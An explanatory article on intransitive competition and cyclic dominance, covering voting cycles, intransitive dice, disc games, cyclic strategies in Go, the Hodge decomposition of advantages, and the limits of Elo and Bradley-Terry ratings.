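# Intransitive Competition and Cyclic Dominance: Why Cyclic Rankings Can Prevent Lasting Progress

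## What it means for a ranking to form a cycle

Competition is intransitive when the relation "beats" runs in a loop, so that no contestant is best. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors, so every sign loses to another. Laird and Schamp's *Competitive intransitivity, population interaction structure, and strategy coexistence* lists strains of the bacterium *E. coli* and the colour types of a lizard among the cases biologists have found. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority preferences can also form a loop, even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

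Cycles matter because many processes replace losers with winners. New laws replace old ones, species crowd out other species, and a new version of a program takes over after beating the old one. If the ranking contains a cycle, a long run of such victories may not be an improvement, even though it looks like one.

### Beating, ranking and cycles

One contestant *beats* another when it wins a direct comparison between the two. A candidate beats a rival if a majority of voters prefer that candidate, a chess program beats another if it wins more than half of their games, and a strain of bacteria beats another if it spreads at the other's expense. The arguments below assume that no contestant beats itself and that there are no ties, so in any pair exactly one beats the other. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, defends the no-ties assumption for elections on the grounds that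 ties are very unlikely in a large electorate and small committees often have a rule for breaking them.

A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. "Taller than" is transitive, for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines rankings as transitive, so by that definition a ranking cannot be cyclic. People who speak of cyclic or *intransitive* rankings use "ranking" more loosely, to mean any full record of who beats whom.

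A *cycle* is a chain of wins that closes on itself. The shortest has three members, since two contestants cannot each beat the other. If there are no ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Cycles of five or more can be shortened in the same way, one member at a time. So a ranking without ties is either transitive or contains a rock-paper-scissors triple.

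A *Condorcet winner* is a contestant that beats every other contestant. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher who proposed judging candidates by one-to-one contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. Candidate A has the most first places, with eight. But C is the Condorcet winner, because it beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The majority ranking in this example is transitive, with C first, then B, D and A.

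Without ties, as *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) points out, at most one contestant can be unbeaten, and that one is the Condorcet winner. Rock-paper-scissors has no Condorcet winner. But every ranking has a *top cycle*, the smallest set of contestants whose members each beat everyone outside the set. If we add a feather that loses to the other three signs, the top cycle is rock, paper and scissors. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) equivalently describes the top cycle as the contestants that can reach every other one by a chain of wins. Rock reaches paper by beating scissors, which beats paper, while the feather can't reach any other sign. If the top cycle has a single member, that member is the Condorcet winner, and otherwise a cycle runs through all its members, as *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) proves.

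### Payoffs, mixtures and equilibrium

A record of who beats whom leaves out how much each win is worth. Game theory puts the numbers back. A *strategy* is one of the ways a player can choose to play, and a *payoff matrix* is a table of what each strategy earns against each other strategy. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, writes rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw:

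| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a *zero-sum game*, one in which each side's gain equals the other's loss, so a single table covers both players.

A *mixture* combines several strategies in fixed proportions, either because one player chooses at random or because different members of a population play differently. Suppose an opponent plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. On average, rock earns −1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6, scissors also earns 1/6, and paper loses 1/3. Rock and scissors are both *best responses* to this opponent, meaning no strategy earns more.

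In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of single signs is an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, because the loser would gain by switching, and after a draw either player would. The only equilibrium is for both players to show each sign with probability one third. Every sign then earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by switching. On average, this mixture breaks even against every strategy, so it is not a best contestant. But it shows that a contest without a best contestant can have an equilibrium if mixtures are allowed.

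The sizes of the payoffs determine where the equilibrium lies. Doubling the stake when rock meets scissors doesn't change which sign beats which, but it moves the equilibrium to one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. A bigger prize for rock produces more paper because paper beats rock. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) leave out the payoff sizes. They draw the game as points joined by arrows, each leading to the winner of a pair, and find that a good deal of a game's behaviour depends on the arrows alone. The process that makes cyclic rankings important also depends only on the arrows.

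### The replacement rule

Suppose one contestant at a time, the *incumbent*, holds the lead. Challengers face it one by one, and it keeps the lead until one beats it and becomes the new incumbent. Suppose also that if any contestants can beat the incumbent, one of them will eventually challenge it.

If a ranking is finite and transitive, repeatedly replacing the incumbent with a challenger that beats it must eventually stop. The third incumbent beats the second, which beats the first, so by transitivity the third also beats the first. By the same reasoning, every incumbent beats all its predecessors. Since no contestant beats itself, a contestant that loses the place never regains it, and *n* contestants allow at most *n* − 1 replacements. Nobody beats the last incumbent. If there are no ties, the last incumbent is the Condorcet winner, and the order in which challengers arrive affects only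 how long the process takes.

In a transitive ranking, a challenger that beats the incumbent also beats everyone the incumbent beats, so it has at least one more win. Laird and Schamp note that win counts in a strict hierarchy of seven strategies run from 0 to 6. Each replacement raises the incumbent's count until it reaches 6. In the most intransitive ranking of seven, every strategy beats exactly three others, so a replacement leaves the count unchanged. Game theorists call a quantity that rises with every improving move a *potential function*. For a finite set of contestants, one exists exactly when the ranking contains no cycle.

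Without a Condorcet winner, every contestant loses to at least one other, so every incumbent is eventually replaced and the process never stops. Because there are only *n* contestants, any run of *n* + 1 successive incumbents must include a repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new incumbent beats the previous one, but after three replacements rock is the incumbent again, so there has been no overall progress.

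Some progress is possible even here. Everyone outside the top cycle loses to everyone inside it, so once a member of the top cycle leads, no outsider can take the lead. Biggar and Shames note that a random walk along the arrows always ends up in a group of points with no arrow leading out, and in a ranking without ties that group is the top cycle. The feather may lead at first, but once rock, paper or scissors replaces it, the feather can't regain the lead, which then only passes among the other three.

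Replacements can continue forever only if losers are allowed to return. If losers left for good, there could be at most *n* − 1 replacements in any ranking, cyclic or not. For example, if rock starts in the lead and is challenged by paper and then scissors, scissors end up in the lead only because rock has been eliminated. If scissors had come before paper, rock would have eliminated them, and paper would have ended up in the lead. The process stops in either case, but the order of arrival determines the winner.

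### A cycle beneath an unbeaten contestant

A ranking can contain a cycle without leading to endless replacement, as Miller shows with a pair of four-way contests. In both, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The only difference is the fourth contestant, v, which beats the other three in one contest and loses to all of them in the other.

If v beats everyone, the place may pass from x to z to y and back to x any number of times, but once v challenges, v takes the place and keeps it. In Miller's version, three voters disagree about x, y and z but all rank v second, and v wins each comparison by two votes to one without being anybody's favourite. The cycle among x, y and z affects only how long it takes v to win the place. If each challenger is drawn at random from the three other contestants, an incumbent in the cycle is as likely to lose to v as to the one contestant in the cycle that beats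 it, so on average there is one replacement within the cycle before v takes over. If v seldom challenges, the cycling can last long enough to look permanent.

When v loses to everyone, the first challenger replaces it, and the other three then keep replacing one another without end. Both rankings contain the same cycle, but they differ in whether any contestant is unbeaten.

### Three things called cycling

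Writers use the word "cycling" for at least three kinds of event, and a cyclic ranking can produce one without the others.

In *successive replacement*, the process described so far, a single place has one holder at a time, and the holder's identity cycles.

*Oscillating shares* occur in a population, where many individuals of each type exist at once and no single one holds the lead. Types that do well against the current mix become more common. When rock is common, paper spreads, which in turn favours scissors, and the proportions may rise and fall in turn while all the types survive. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes three-strategy populations in which these swings stay the same size and others in which they grow with each cycle. The shares can also stay constant in a large population with exactly a third of each type, even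 though its members keep beating one another and the ranking is still cyclic.

*A learner's changing strategy* is different again, because the movement comes from players reacting to each other. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies two players who take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last action. When every action has exactly one best response, the next action depends only on the last one, and since there are finitely many actions, the sequence must eventually repeat. In rock-paper-scissors it runs rock, paper, scissors, rock. If both players receive the same payoff, each change of action must raise that payoff, which cannot continue forever, so play settles on a pair of actions that are best responses to each other.

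This kind of cycling does not need a cyclic ranking. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Neither heads nor tails beats the other, and a cycle of wins needs at least three options. But the player who wants a difference switches, the player who wants a match then switches too, and after four moves both coins are back where they started.

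### Endless change that is also progress

The stopping argument relied on there being finitely many contestants. With infinitely many, a transitive ranking can go on forever. Nachbar imagines a game in which a player names a number from 0 up to but not including 1 and wins a billion dollars with that probability. Larger numbers beat smaller ones, so the ranking is transitive, but it has no highest member because there is always a better choice, such as 0.99 over 0.9 and 0.999 over 0.99. Art of Problem Solving's *Ascending chain condition* gives the general principle that an ordered set has no endless climbs exactly when every non-empty subset has a member with nothing above it in that subset. Every finite ordered set meets this condition.

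Replacement in Nachbar's game never ends, and every incumbent beats all the earlier ones. So a process that never stops may be improving forever rather than cycling. The gains can still become tiny, since once the incumbent reaches 0.9, all later improvements together add less than 0.1.

A steady succession of new leaders also doesn't prove that a process is improving. Suppose contestants are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and each one beats its immediate predecessor but loses to everyone before that. If only newcomers may challenge the leader, in order, no former leader ever returns, and contestant 100 takes the lead after 99 straight replacements. Yet it would lose to 98 of the 99 contestants before it. Counting replacements or checking for repeated leaders would not reveal this; the current leader has to be tested against former ones.

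## How cyclic rankings arise

Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic by design, but cycles can also arise unplanned, even when no individual part is cyclic. Voters who each have consistent preferences can produce a cycle when their votes are combined. Dice can also form cycles, as can contestants whose strengths work only against some opponents and players who treat different opponents differently.

### Adding up consistent rankings

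The standard voting example, which goes back to Condorcet, has three voters and three options. The first voter ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B.

| Choice | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Every voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority's is a cycle because a different pair of voters makes up each majority. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

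A consistent voter can agree with at most two of the three results, because agreeing with all three would make the voter's own preferences cyclic. So at least one result has the support of no more than two thirds of the voters. In Condorcet's example, each result has exactly two thirds. In a cycle of four, a consistent voter can agree with three of the four results, which raises the limit to three quarters, and it keeps rising as cycles get longer. A rule requiring more than two thirds for every win would therefore prevent cycles of three but not longer ones.

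Three is also the smallest number of voters that can produce a cycle. With two voters, one option beats another only if both prefer it, so a cycle would require each voter's own preferences to be cyclic.

A cycle of three is the simplest case. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any pattern of pairwise wins, there is a set of voters, each with consistent preferences, whose majority votes produce it.

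The proof constructs the voters directly, as *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes. Each pair of options gets two voters. If a is supposed to beat b, the first voter ranks a first, b second and all the other options after them in some order. The second voter ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by a and then b. Both voters prefer a to b but disagree about every other pair, so their votes cancel on every pair except a and b.

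Four options form six pairs, so the recipe uses twelve voters. On any given pair, the two voters assigned to it agree and the other ten split evenly, so the intended option always wins 7–5. For three options, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the recipe uses six voters, who cast each of Condorcet's three ballots twice.

McGarvey's method uses *n*(*n* − 1) voters for *n* options, or 9,900 for a hundred options, which is far more than necessary. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) traces the later improvements. Richard Stearns reduced the number to *n* + 2 in 1959, or 102 for a hundred options, and in 1964 Paul Erdős and Leo Moser showed that the number needed grows only in proportion to *n*/log *n*.

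That number still grows, so no committee of fixed size can produce every pattern. Bachmeier and colleagues show why by counting. With 19 options there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ possible patterns of wins, but three voters can cast only about 3 × 10⁵⁰ different sets of ballots, so they cannot produce at least nine patterns in ten. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, report that three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options but not every pattern on eight. They proved that the smallest number of options with a pattern five voters cannot produce is between 13 and 22. One of the patterns that five voters cannot produce has 23 options, each of which beats exactly eleven others. Reversing any single result in it gives a pattern that five voters can produce.

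A small committee can't produce every possible pattern of majority preferences, but three voters are enough for a cycle. McGarvey's theorem covers which patterns are possible, not how often they occur, and cycles are rare in large real elections.

### Comparison by chance

Dice can form a cycle without any voters. Akin (2019), in *Generalized Intransitive Dice*, gives three six-sided dice with unusual numbers:

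- Die A: 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9
- Die B: 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8
- Die C: 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7

Two players each roll a die, and the higher number wins. Each number appears twice on its die, so any two dice have nine equally likely combinations, and we can count the wins.

| Contest | Winning combinations | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5/9 |
| B against C | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5/9 |
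| C against A | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5/9 |

Die A beats die B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 56% of the time. No die is best, so whoever picks second can always take the one that beats the first player's choice.

People expect otherwise because they think of a better die as one that rolls higher numbers on average, and comparisons of averages are transitive. If A averages two points more than B, and B averages one point more than C, then A averages three points more than C. Average leads always add in this way, so they cannot all be positive around a loop.

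The chance of winning doesn't add up this way, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. All three dice average exactly 5. Against B, A wins five of the nine combinations by a total of 16 points and loses the other four, also by a total of 16. Half of its winning points come from 9 against 1, which counts as one win, just like 9 against 8. A die can therefore win more often than it loses without having a higher average.

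One die can beat another most of the time even if its average roll is lower. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (Polymath, 2022) credits the statistician Bradley Efron with discovering, in the 1960s, a cycle of four dice in which each die beats the next two times in three. One of them has four 4s and two 0s, and another has a 3 on every face. The first averages only 2.67, but it beats the second whenever it rolls a 4. The die of 3s beats a die with two 6s and four 2s, which beats a die with three 5s and three 1s, which beats the die with 4s and 0s.

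These cycles are closely related to Condorcet's. Rolling dice A, B and C together gives 27 equally likely results, and each result ranks the dice from highest to lowest, like a voter with a consistent ranking. A ranks above B in 15 of the 27 results, B above C in 15, and C above A in 15. Any two of these outcomes can occur in the same roll, but all three cannot.

Akin also proved a counterpart to McGarvey's theorem for dice. For any pattern of pairwise wins, there is a set of dice that beat one another in exactly that pattern, provided they have enough faces. The dice can all have the same average.

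If two dice have the same average, knowing how each did against a third may not help predict which of the two wins. Polymath studied random *n*-sided dice whose faces show numbers from 1 to *n* and have the same total as an ordinary *n*-sided die. If A beats B and B beats C, the chance that A beats C approaches one half as the number of faces grows. All eight patterns of wins among three such dice become equally likely, and two of the eight are cycles, so three random dice form a cycle about a quarter of the time. With four dice, the patterns do not become equally likely. *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) proves that transitive patterns come up more than three eighths of the time, which is the share they would have if all patterns were equally likely.

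The one-in-four figure depends heavily on how the dice are drawn. Computer experiments before Polymath's proof suggested that, for most other kinds of random dice, knowing that A beats B and B beats C helps predict whether A beats C.

### Strengths that work only against some opponents

Most contests depend on several traits at once. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) mentions research that relates an elephant seal's success in competition to its mass, length, age and time of arrival on the beach. But if each trait just adds points to a total and the higher total wins, the ranking is transitive however many traits there are. A cycle can arise only if the value of a trait depends on the opponent.

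Suppose four boxers hit equally hard. Each always aims at one particular side of the opponent's body and always leaves one side of their own open.

| Boxer | Aims at the opponent's | Leaves open their own | As two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | left | left | (1, 1) |
| Q | right | left | (−1, 1) |
| R | right | right | (−1, −1) |
| S | left | right | (1, −1) |

P beats Q because P's punches land on Q's open left side, while Q punches at the side P is guarding. For the same reason, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P. P and R draw because neither can land a punch, and Q and S draw because both can. No boxer is better than the others overall, since each wins one of their three fights, loses one and draws one.

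The two numbers in the last column let us calculate these results. The first is the side a boxer aims at and the second is the side left open, with 1 for left and −1 for right. If x has the numbers x₁ and x₂, and y has y₁ and y₂, then x₁y₂ is positive when x aims at the side y leaves open, and y₁x₂ is positive when y aims at the side x leaves open. So x's advantage over y is

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

For P against Q this is 1 × 1 − 1 × (−1) = 2, and for P against R it is −1 − (−1) = 0.

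Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, generalise rock-paper-scissors to the *disc game*. Each contestant is a point in a disc centred on (0, 0), and x = (x₁, x₂) beats y = (y₁, y₂) when x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is positive. Three points at the same distance from the centre and 120 degrees apart beat one another in the same cycle as rock, paper and scissors.

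Except for the centre, every point in the disc loses to a rotated copy of itself. To see this, turn the point (x₁, x₂) a quarter-turn clockwise, which gives (x₂, −x₁). The copy's advantage over the original is

x₂ × x₂ − (−x₁) × x₁ = x₁² + x₂²,

which is positive unless both numbers are zero. For example, (0.8, −0.6) beats (0.6, 0.8) by 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so the copy is always in the disc too. The centre draws with everyone, so nothing beats it, but it doesn't beat anything either. The disc game has no Condorcet winner.

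Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, express the rule in terms of angles. The point that lies clockwise of the other by less than half a turn wins, and its advantage is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. A quarter-turn gives the biggest advantage, but one degree is enough to win. A contestant that keeps beating its last version by one degree returns to where it started after 360 wins, and a program that trains by beating itself can cycle in the same way.

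Moving a point outward doesn't help, because it still beats one half of the disc and loses to the other half. Doubling its distance from the centre doubles the margins of both its wins and its losses.

A cycle can form only if the contestants are spread around the centre. Suppose every boxer leaves the left side equally open, so that x₂ and y₂ are both 1. The formula then becomes x₁ − y₁, a difference between two scores, so the ranking is transitive. More generally, if all the contestants lie within an arc of less than half a turn, the one furthest clockwise beats all the rest.

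Few real contests are as simple as a single disc game, but Strang and colleagues show that any zero-sum payoff table is a sum of disc games. Each contestant has a position in every disc, and its advantages over an opponent in each disc add up to its total advantage. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues extend this to contests where traits vary continuously, showing that a sum of disc games can approximate the true payoffs to any accuracy. Transitive tables are also sums of disc games, so being able to write a contest this way is not evidence of a cycle.

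The method needs only match results, not information about the contestants' traits. Strang and colleagues applied it to Pokémon, a video game series in which creatures of different types fight each other. The method recovered the types and found a rock-paper-scissors cycle among them.

They also applied it to a simple form of poker with a single round of betting and found a trade-off between bluffing and calling, similar to the one the boxers face. A frequent bluffer does well against people who fold easily, and someone who calls a lot does well against the bluffer. A player who bets only on good cards makes money from the frequent caller but little from the person who folds easily, who meanwhile makes small gains. No single amount of bluffing is best against all of them.

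### Strategies that recognise their opponents

Each boxer in the example above fights every opponent the same way. In a game with many moves, a player can respond to what the opponent does, which makes far larger cycles possible. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that games like chess and Go contain enormous cycles, using strategies that signal their identities to each other through their moves.

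Suppose three Go players agree beforehand that each will place their first stone on a different agreed point. They also agree that the first player beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. When two of them play, each identifies the other by their first stone, and whoever is supposed to lose resigns. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the players need no skill at Go to produce it.

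Czarnecki and colleagues generalise the trick. They call a game *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other *n* bits of information (one of 2ⁿ possible messages) while both a win and a loss are still possible. They proved that, for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains strategies that produce exactly those results.

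In the proof, every strategy has a number and a copy of the table of results. A player with strategy *i* uses the opening moves to spell out *i* in binary and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both players then look up the result for that pair and steer the game towards it. The table can contain any results because the player who is supposed to lose has to cooperate.

How long a cycle this gives depends on how much the players can say before the result is settled:

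- In rock-paper-scissors the first move decides the game, so the players can't send anything.
- Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies in any pattern of wins, draws and losses. That is a tiny sample, since the game has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently.
- Go allows at least 1,000 bits. Each player can fill their own half of the board, which has 180 points, and use the order of the stones as the message. Players can resign at any time, so both results stay possible throughout. This gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits.

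Reversing one result is enough to create such a cycle. Numbered strategies form a transitive ranking if each beats all those with lower numbers. If strategy 1 instead beats the highest-numbered strategy and all other results stay the same, every strategy becomes part of one long cycle.

These strategies are mostly weak. Czarnecki and colleagues describe them as very weak overall, though stronger than strategies designed to lose, and think people are unlikely to play them. A member of the giant Go cycle fills half the board in an order that encodes a number, regardless of what its opponent does. A short code weakens a player much less. The three players in the example each give up one stone and could play excellent Go against everyone else. But each still has to deliberately lose to one of the others, which nobody trying to win would do.

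In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so none of them plays perfectly. Go also has, in principle, a strategy that no opponent can beat over a pair of games, one with each colour, because the game is finite and both players can see everything. That strategy can't belong to the cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and if it took the lead, no member of the cycle could take the lead from it.

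## Separating overall strength from cyclic advantage

The four boxers in the last section hit equally hard, so only aim and guard decided their fights. Suppose P now hits harder than the rest, which adds 3 to P's advantage over every opponent. S still gains 2 by aiming at the side P leaves open, but P now beats S by 1. P beats everyone, and the record of wins no longer contains a cycle, although the advantage that produced it hasn't changed.

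In most contests, part of a contestant's advantage holds against everybody and part depends on the opponent. If we know the margin of each win, we can separate the two parts and measure how much of the contest is cyclic.

### Ratings plus a remainder

Give every pair a number, the *advantage* of i over j, which is positive if i beats j. It could be an average margin in points. The advantage of j over i is the same number with the opposite sign. The decomposition writes each advantage as

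advantage of i over j = (rating of i − rating of j) + cyclic remainder.

A *rating* is one number per contestant. One contestant's advantage over another is the difference between their ratings plus a remainder. Any ratings would satisfy this equation, because the remainder could make up the difference. We therefore require each contestant's remainders against its opponents to add up to zero, so that the remainder favours nobody overall. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove in *The Network HHD* that every set of advantages then splits in exactly one way, if we also require the ratings to add up to zero.

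Mathematicians call this the *Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition*, after a result in physics that separates a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. (Game theorists similarly split games into a part with a potential function and a "harmonic" part.) *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applies it to ranking and shows that if everyone has met everyone, a contestant's rating is its total advantage divided by the number of contestants. For the boxers, P's rating is 3 higher than each of the others', and the remainder is the original advantages from aim and guard.

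Suppose there is a cycle in which A beats B by 3, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1. A's advantages are 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so A's rating is 2/3. B's are −3 and 1, for a rating of −2/3. C's are 1 and −1, for a rating of 0.

| Pair | Advantage | Difference of ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
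| Sum around the loop | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Going around the loop, we add each rating once and subtract it once, so the ratings cancel and the loop sum of 5 comes entirely from the remainders. With three contestants, the remainder must also be the same for each pair in the loop, because each contestant's remainders sum to zero. For example, A's remainder against B must equal C's remainder against A.

The ratings rank C above B, although B beats C, because B's heavy loss to A lowers its rating, even though that loss has no bearing on how B does against C. The ratings also rank A above C, although C beats A. The order A, B, C would get only one pair wrong, but the decomposition minimizes the sum of squared errors between the rating differences and the sizes of the advantages, rather than the number of wrongly predicted winners.

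We can also use squares to measure how much of a contest is cyclic. The squared advantages add up to 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, the squared rating differences to 8/3, and the squared remainders to 25/3. Cebra and Strang (2022) point out in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* that the sums for the rating differences and remainders always add up to the sum for the advantages, so we can treat them as shares of the total. This contest is 24% transitive and 76% cyclic.

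A three-way contest can have a large cyclic share without containing a cycle. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that the contest is always transitive if the cyclic share is at most one third and always a cycle if the share is above two thirds. In between, it can be either.

### Advantages that add up

If the remainder is zero for every pair, the advantages add up to zero around every loop. Exchange rates work similarly. If a pound buys 1.25 dollars and a dollar buys 160 yen, a pound has to buy 200 yen, or traders could profit by changing money in a circle. Strang and colleagues borrow the term from finance and call a contest without a remainder "arbitrage free", or *perfectly transitive*.

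For contests of chance, the measure of advantage is the logarithm of the odds. A contestant that wins 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and one that wins half the time has even odds, whose logarithm is zero. In a perfectly transitive contest, advantages add, so odds multiply. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B and B has 3 to 1 against C, A has 9 to 1 against C and wins 90% of the time.

This condition is much stronger than ordinary transitivity. Strang and colleagues give the example of A beating B 99% of the time, B beating C 99% of the time, and A beating C 51% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. But multiplying the two odds of 99 to 1 should give A odds of 9,801 to 1 against C, and A's actual odds are barely better than even. C has some advantage against A in particular, which appears in the remainder but not in the list of winners.

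### Counting cycles and measuring them

An older way to measure intransitivity is to count the rock-paper-scissors triples. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith found that this takes only the number of wins of each contestant. With *n* contestants and no ties, the number of cyclic triples is

*n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/12 − ½ × (the sum of the squared win totals).

The formula comes from counting the triples that aren't cyclic. Each of these has exactly one member that beats the other two. A contestant with *w* wins is that member in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of contestants it beat. Adding these up over all contestants and subtracting the sum from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic triples.

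For three contestants the first term is 3 × 2 × 5/12 = 2.5. In rock-paper-scissors each sign has one win, so the squares add up to 3, and subtracting half of that from 2.5 leaves 1 cyclic triple. In a transitive ranking the win totals are 2, 1 and 0, so the squares add up to 5, and subtracting half of that leaves 0. Of the seven-strategy rankings in the first section, the strict hierarchy has no cyclic triples, and the ranking in which every strategy beats three others has 14 out of 35, the most possible for seven strategies. As the number of strategies grows, the highest possible share falls towards one quarter.

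The count ignores margins. Strang and colleagues compare it with the size of the cyclic remainder, which they measure as the square root of the sum of its squares, in three contests:

| A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Cyclic triples | Size of the cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 1 | 7.96 |
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 1 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 0 | 5.29 |

The count rates the first two contests as equally intransitive, although all three matchups in the second are nearly even. It classifies the third as a perfect hierarchy, but would classify it as a cycle if C's chance against A rose by two percentage points, even though the remainder would hardly change.

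Which measure to use depends on the question. Under the replacement rule, only who wins matters, so the second contest cycles and the third does not, provided each comparison runs long enough to find the true favourite. The remainder is more useful for predicting single games or for judging whether a small change could create or remove a cycle.

Counting cyclic triples can also miss cycles when some pairs have never met. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A never meets C and B never meets D, there is no complete triple to count. The decomposition covers cycles of any length and needs only the pairs that have met. A contestant's rating is then its average advantage over the opponents it faced plus those opponents' average rating, so wins over weak opponents raise it less.

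Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ratings, and they also ask which comparisons it comes from. Suppose a crowd of gourmets has cyclic collective preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Ratings would then be useless for ordering truffles and caviar but quite dependable for ordering truffles and pizza.

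The remainder can also be large by accident. Strang and colleagues work out how much of it to expect when contestants are drawn at random from some population and all of them meet. Let ρ be the correlation between a contestant's advantage over one opponent and its advantage over another. The expected cyclic part, as a share of the expected total, is

(1 − 2ρ)(1 − 2/*n*).

The correlation ρ ranges from 0 to ½. It can't exceed ½ because, even when ratings explain everything, half of the variation in an advantage comes from the opponent's rating. At ρ = ½ the cyclic share is zero, and Cebra and Strang prove that under certain smoothness conditions competition approaches this case as competitors become more similar. At ρ = 0, a contestant's advantage over one opponent doesn't help predict its advantage over another, and the expected cyclic share among ten contestants is 80%.

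Random error behaves like the case of ρ = 0. If we estimate each pair's advantage from a few games and the errors are independent, the cyclic remainder contains 80% of the squared error with ten contestants and 98% with a hundred. A record of only a few games per pair can therefore look strongly cyclic even when the contestants form a plain hierarchy. For the same reason, Strang and colleagues warn against filling in missing pairs with random guesses.

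### What a single rating assumes

Most rating systems keep the ratings and drop the remainder. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each contestant has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both contestants' strengths. A contestant with strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating one with strength 1. The rating is the logarithm of the strength, so the difference between two ratings is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Strang and colleagues prove that only perfectly transitive contests fit this model exactly.

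The *Elo system*, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, estimates such ratings game by game. Before a game, it turns the difference between the two ratings into a predicted chance of winning. After the game, it changes both ratings by the prediction error times a fixed step. On the logarithmic scale, a lead of 1 predicts that the favourite wins 73% of the time. With a step of 0.1, the favourite gains 0.027 for winning and loses 0.073 for losing, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

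Neither system can represent a cycle, because ratings can't keep rising all the way around a loop. If three contestants each beat the next 99% of the time, the best-fitting ratings are all equal, so each contestant's predicted chance of winning any game is 50%.

Elo ratings fitted to an uneven cycle pick the wrong favourite in some matchups. If we read the advantages of 3, 1 and 1 from the worked example as log-odds, A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. The best-fitting Elo ratings are about 0.3 for A, 0 for C and −0.3 for B. They give C a 57% chance of beating B and A a 57% chance of beating C, although B and C are the actual favourites in those matchups.

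Elo can misrank players even when the game is transitive. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) consider a player who narrowly beats two others, one of whom easily beats the other. Suppose the first player wins 55% of games against each, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. Elo rates the second player highest, although the first is the Condorcet winner.

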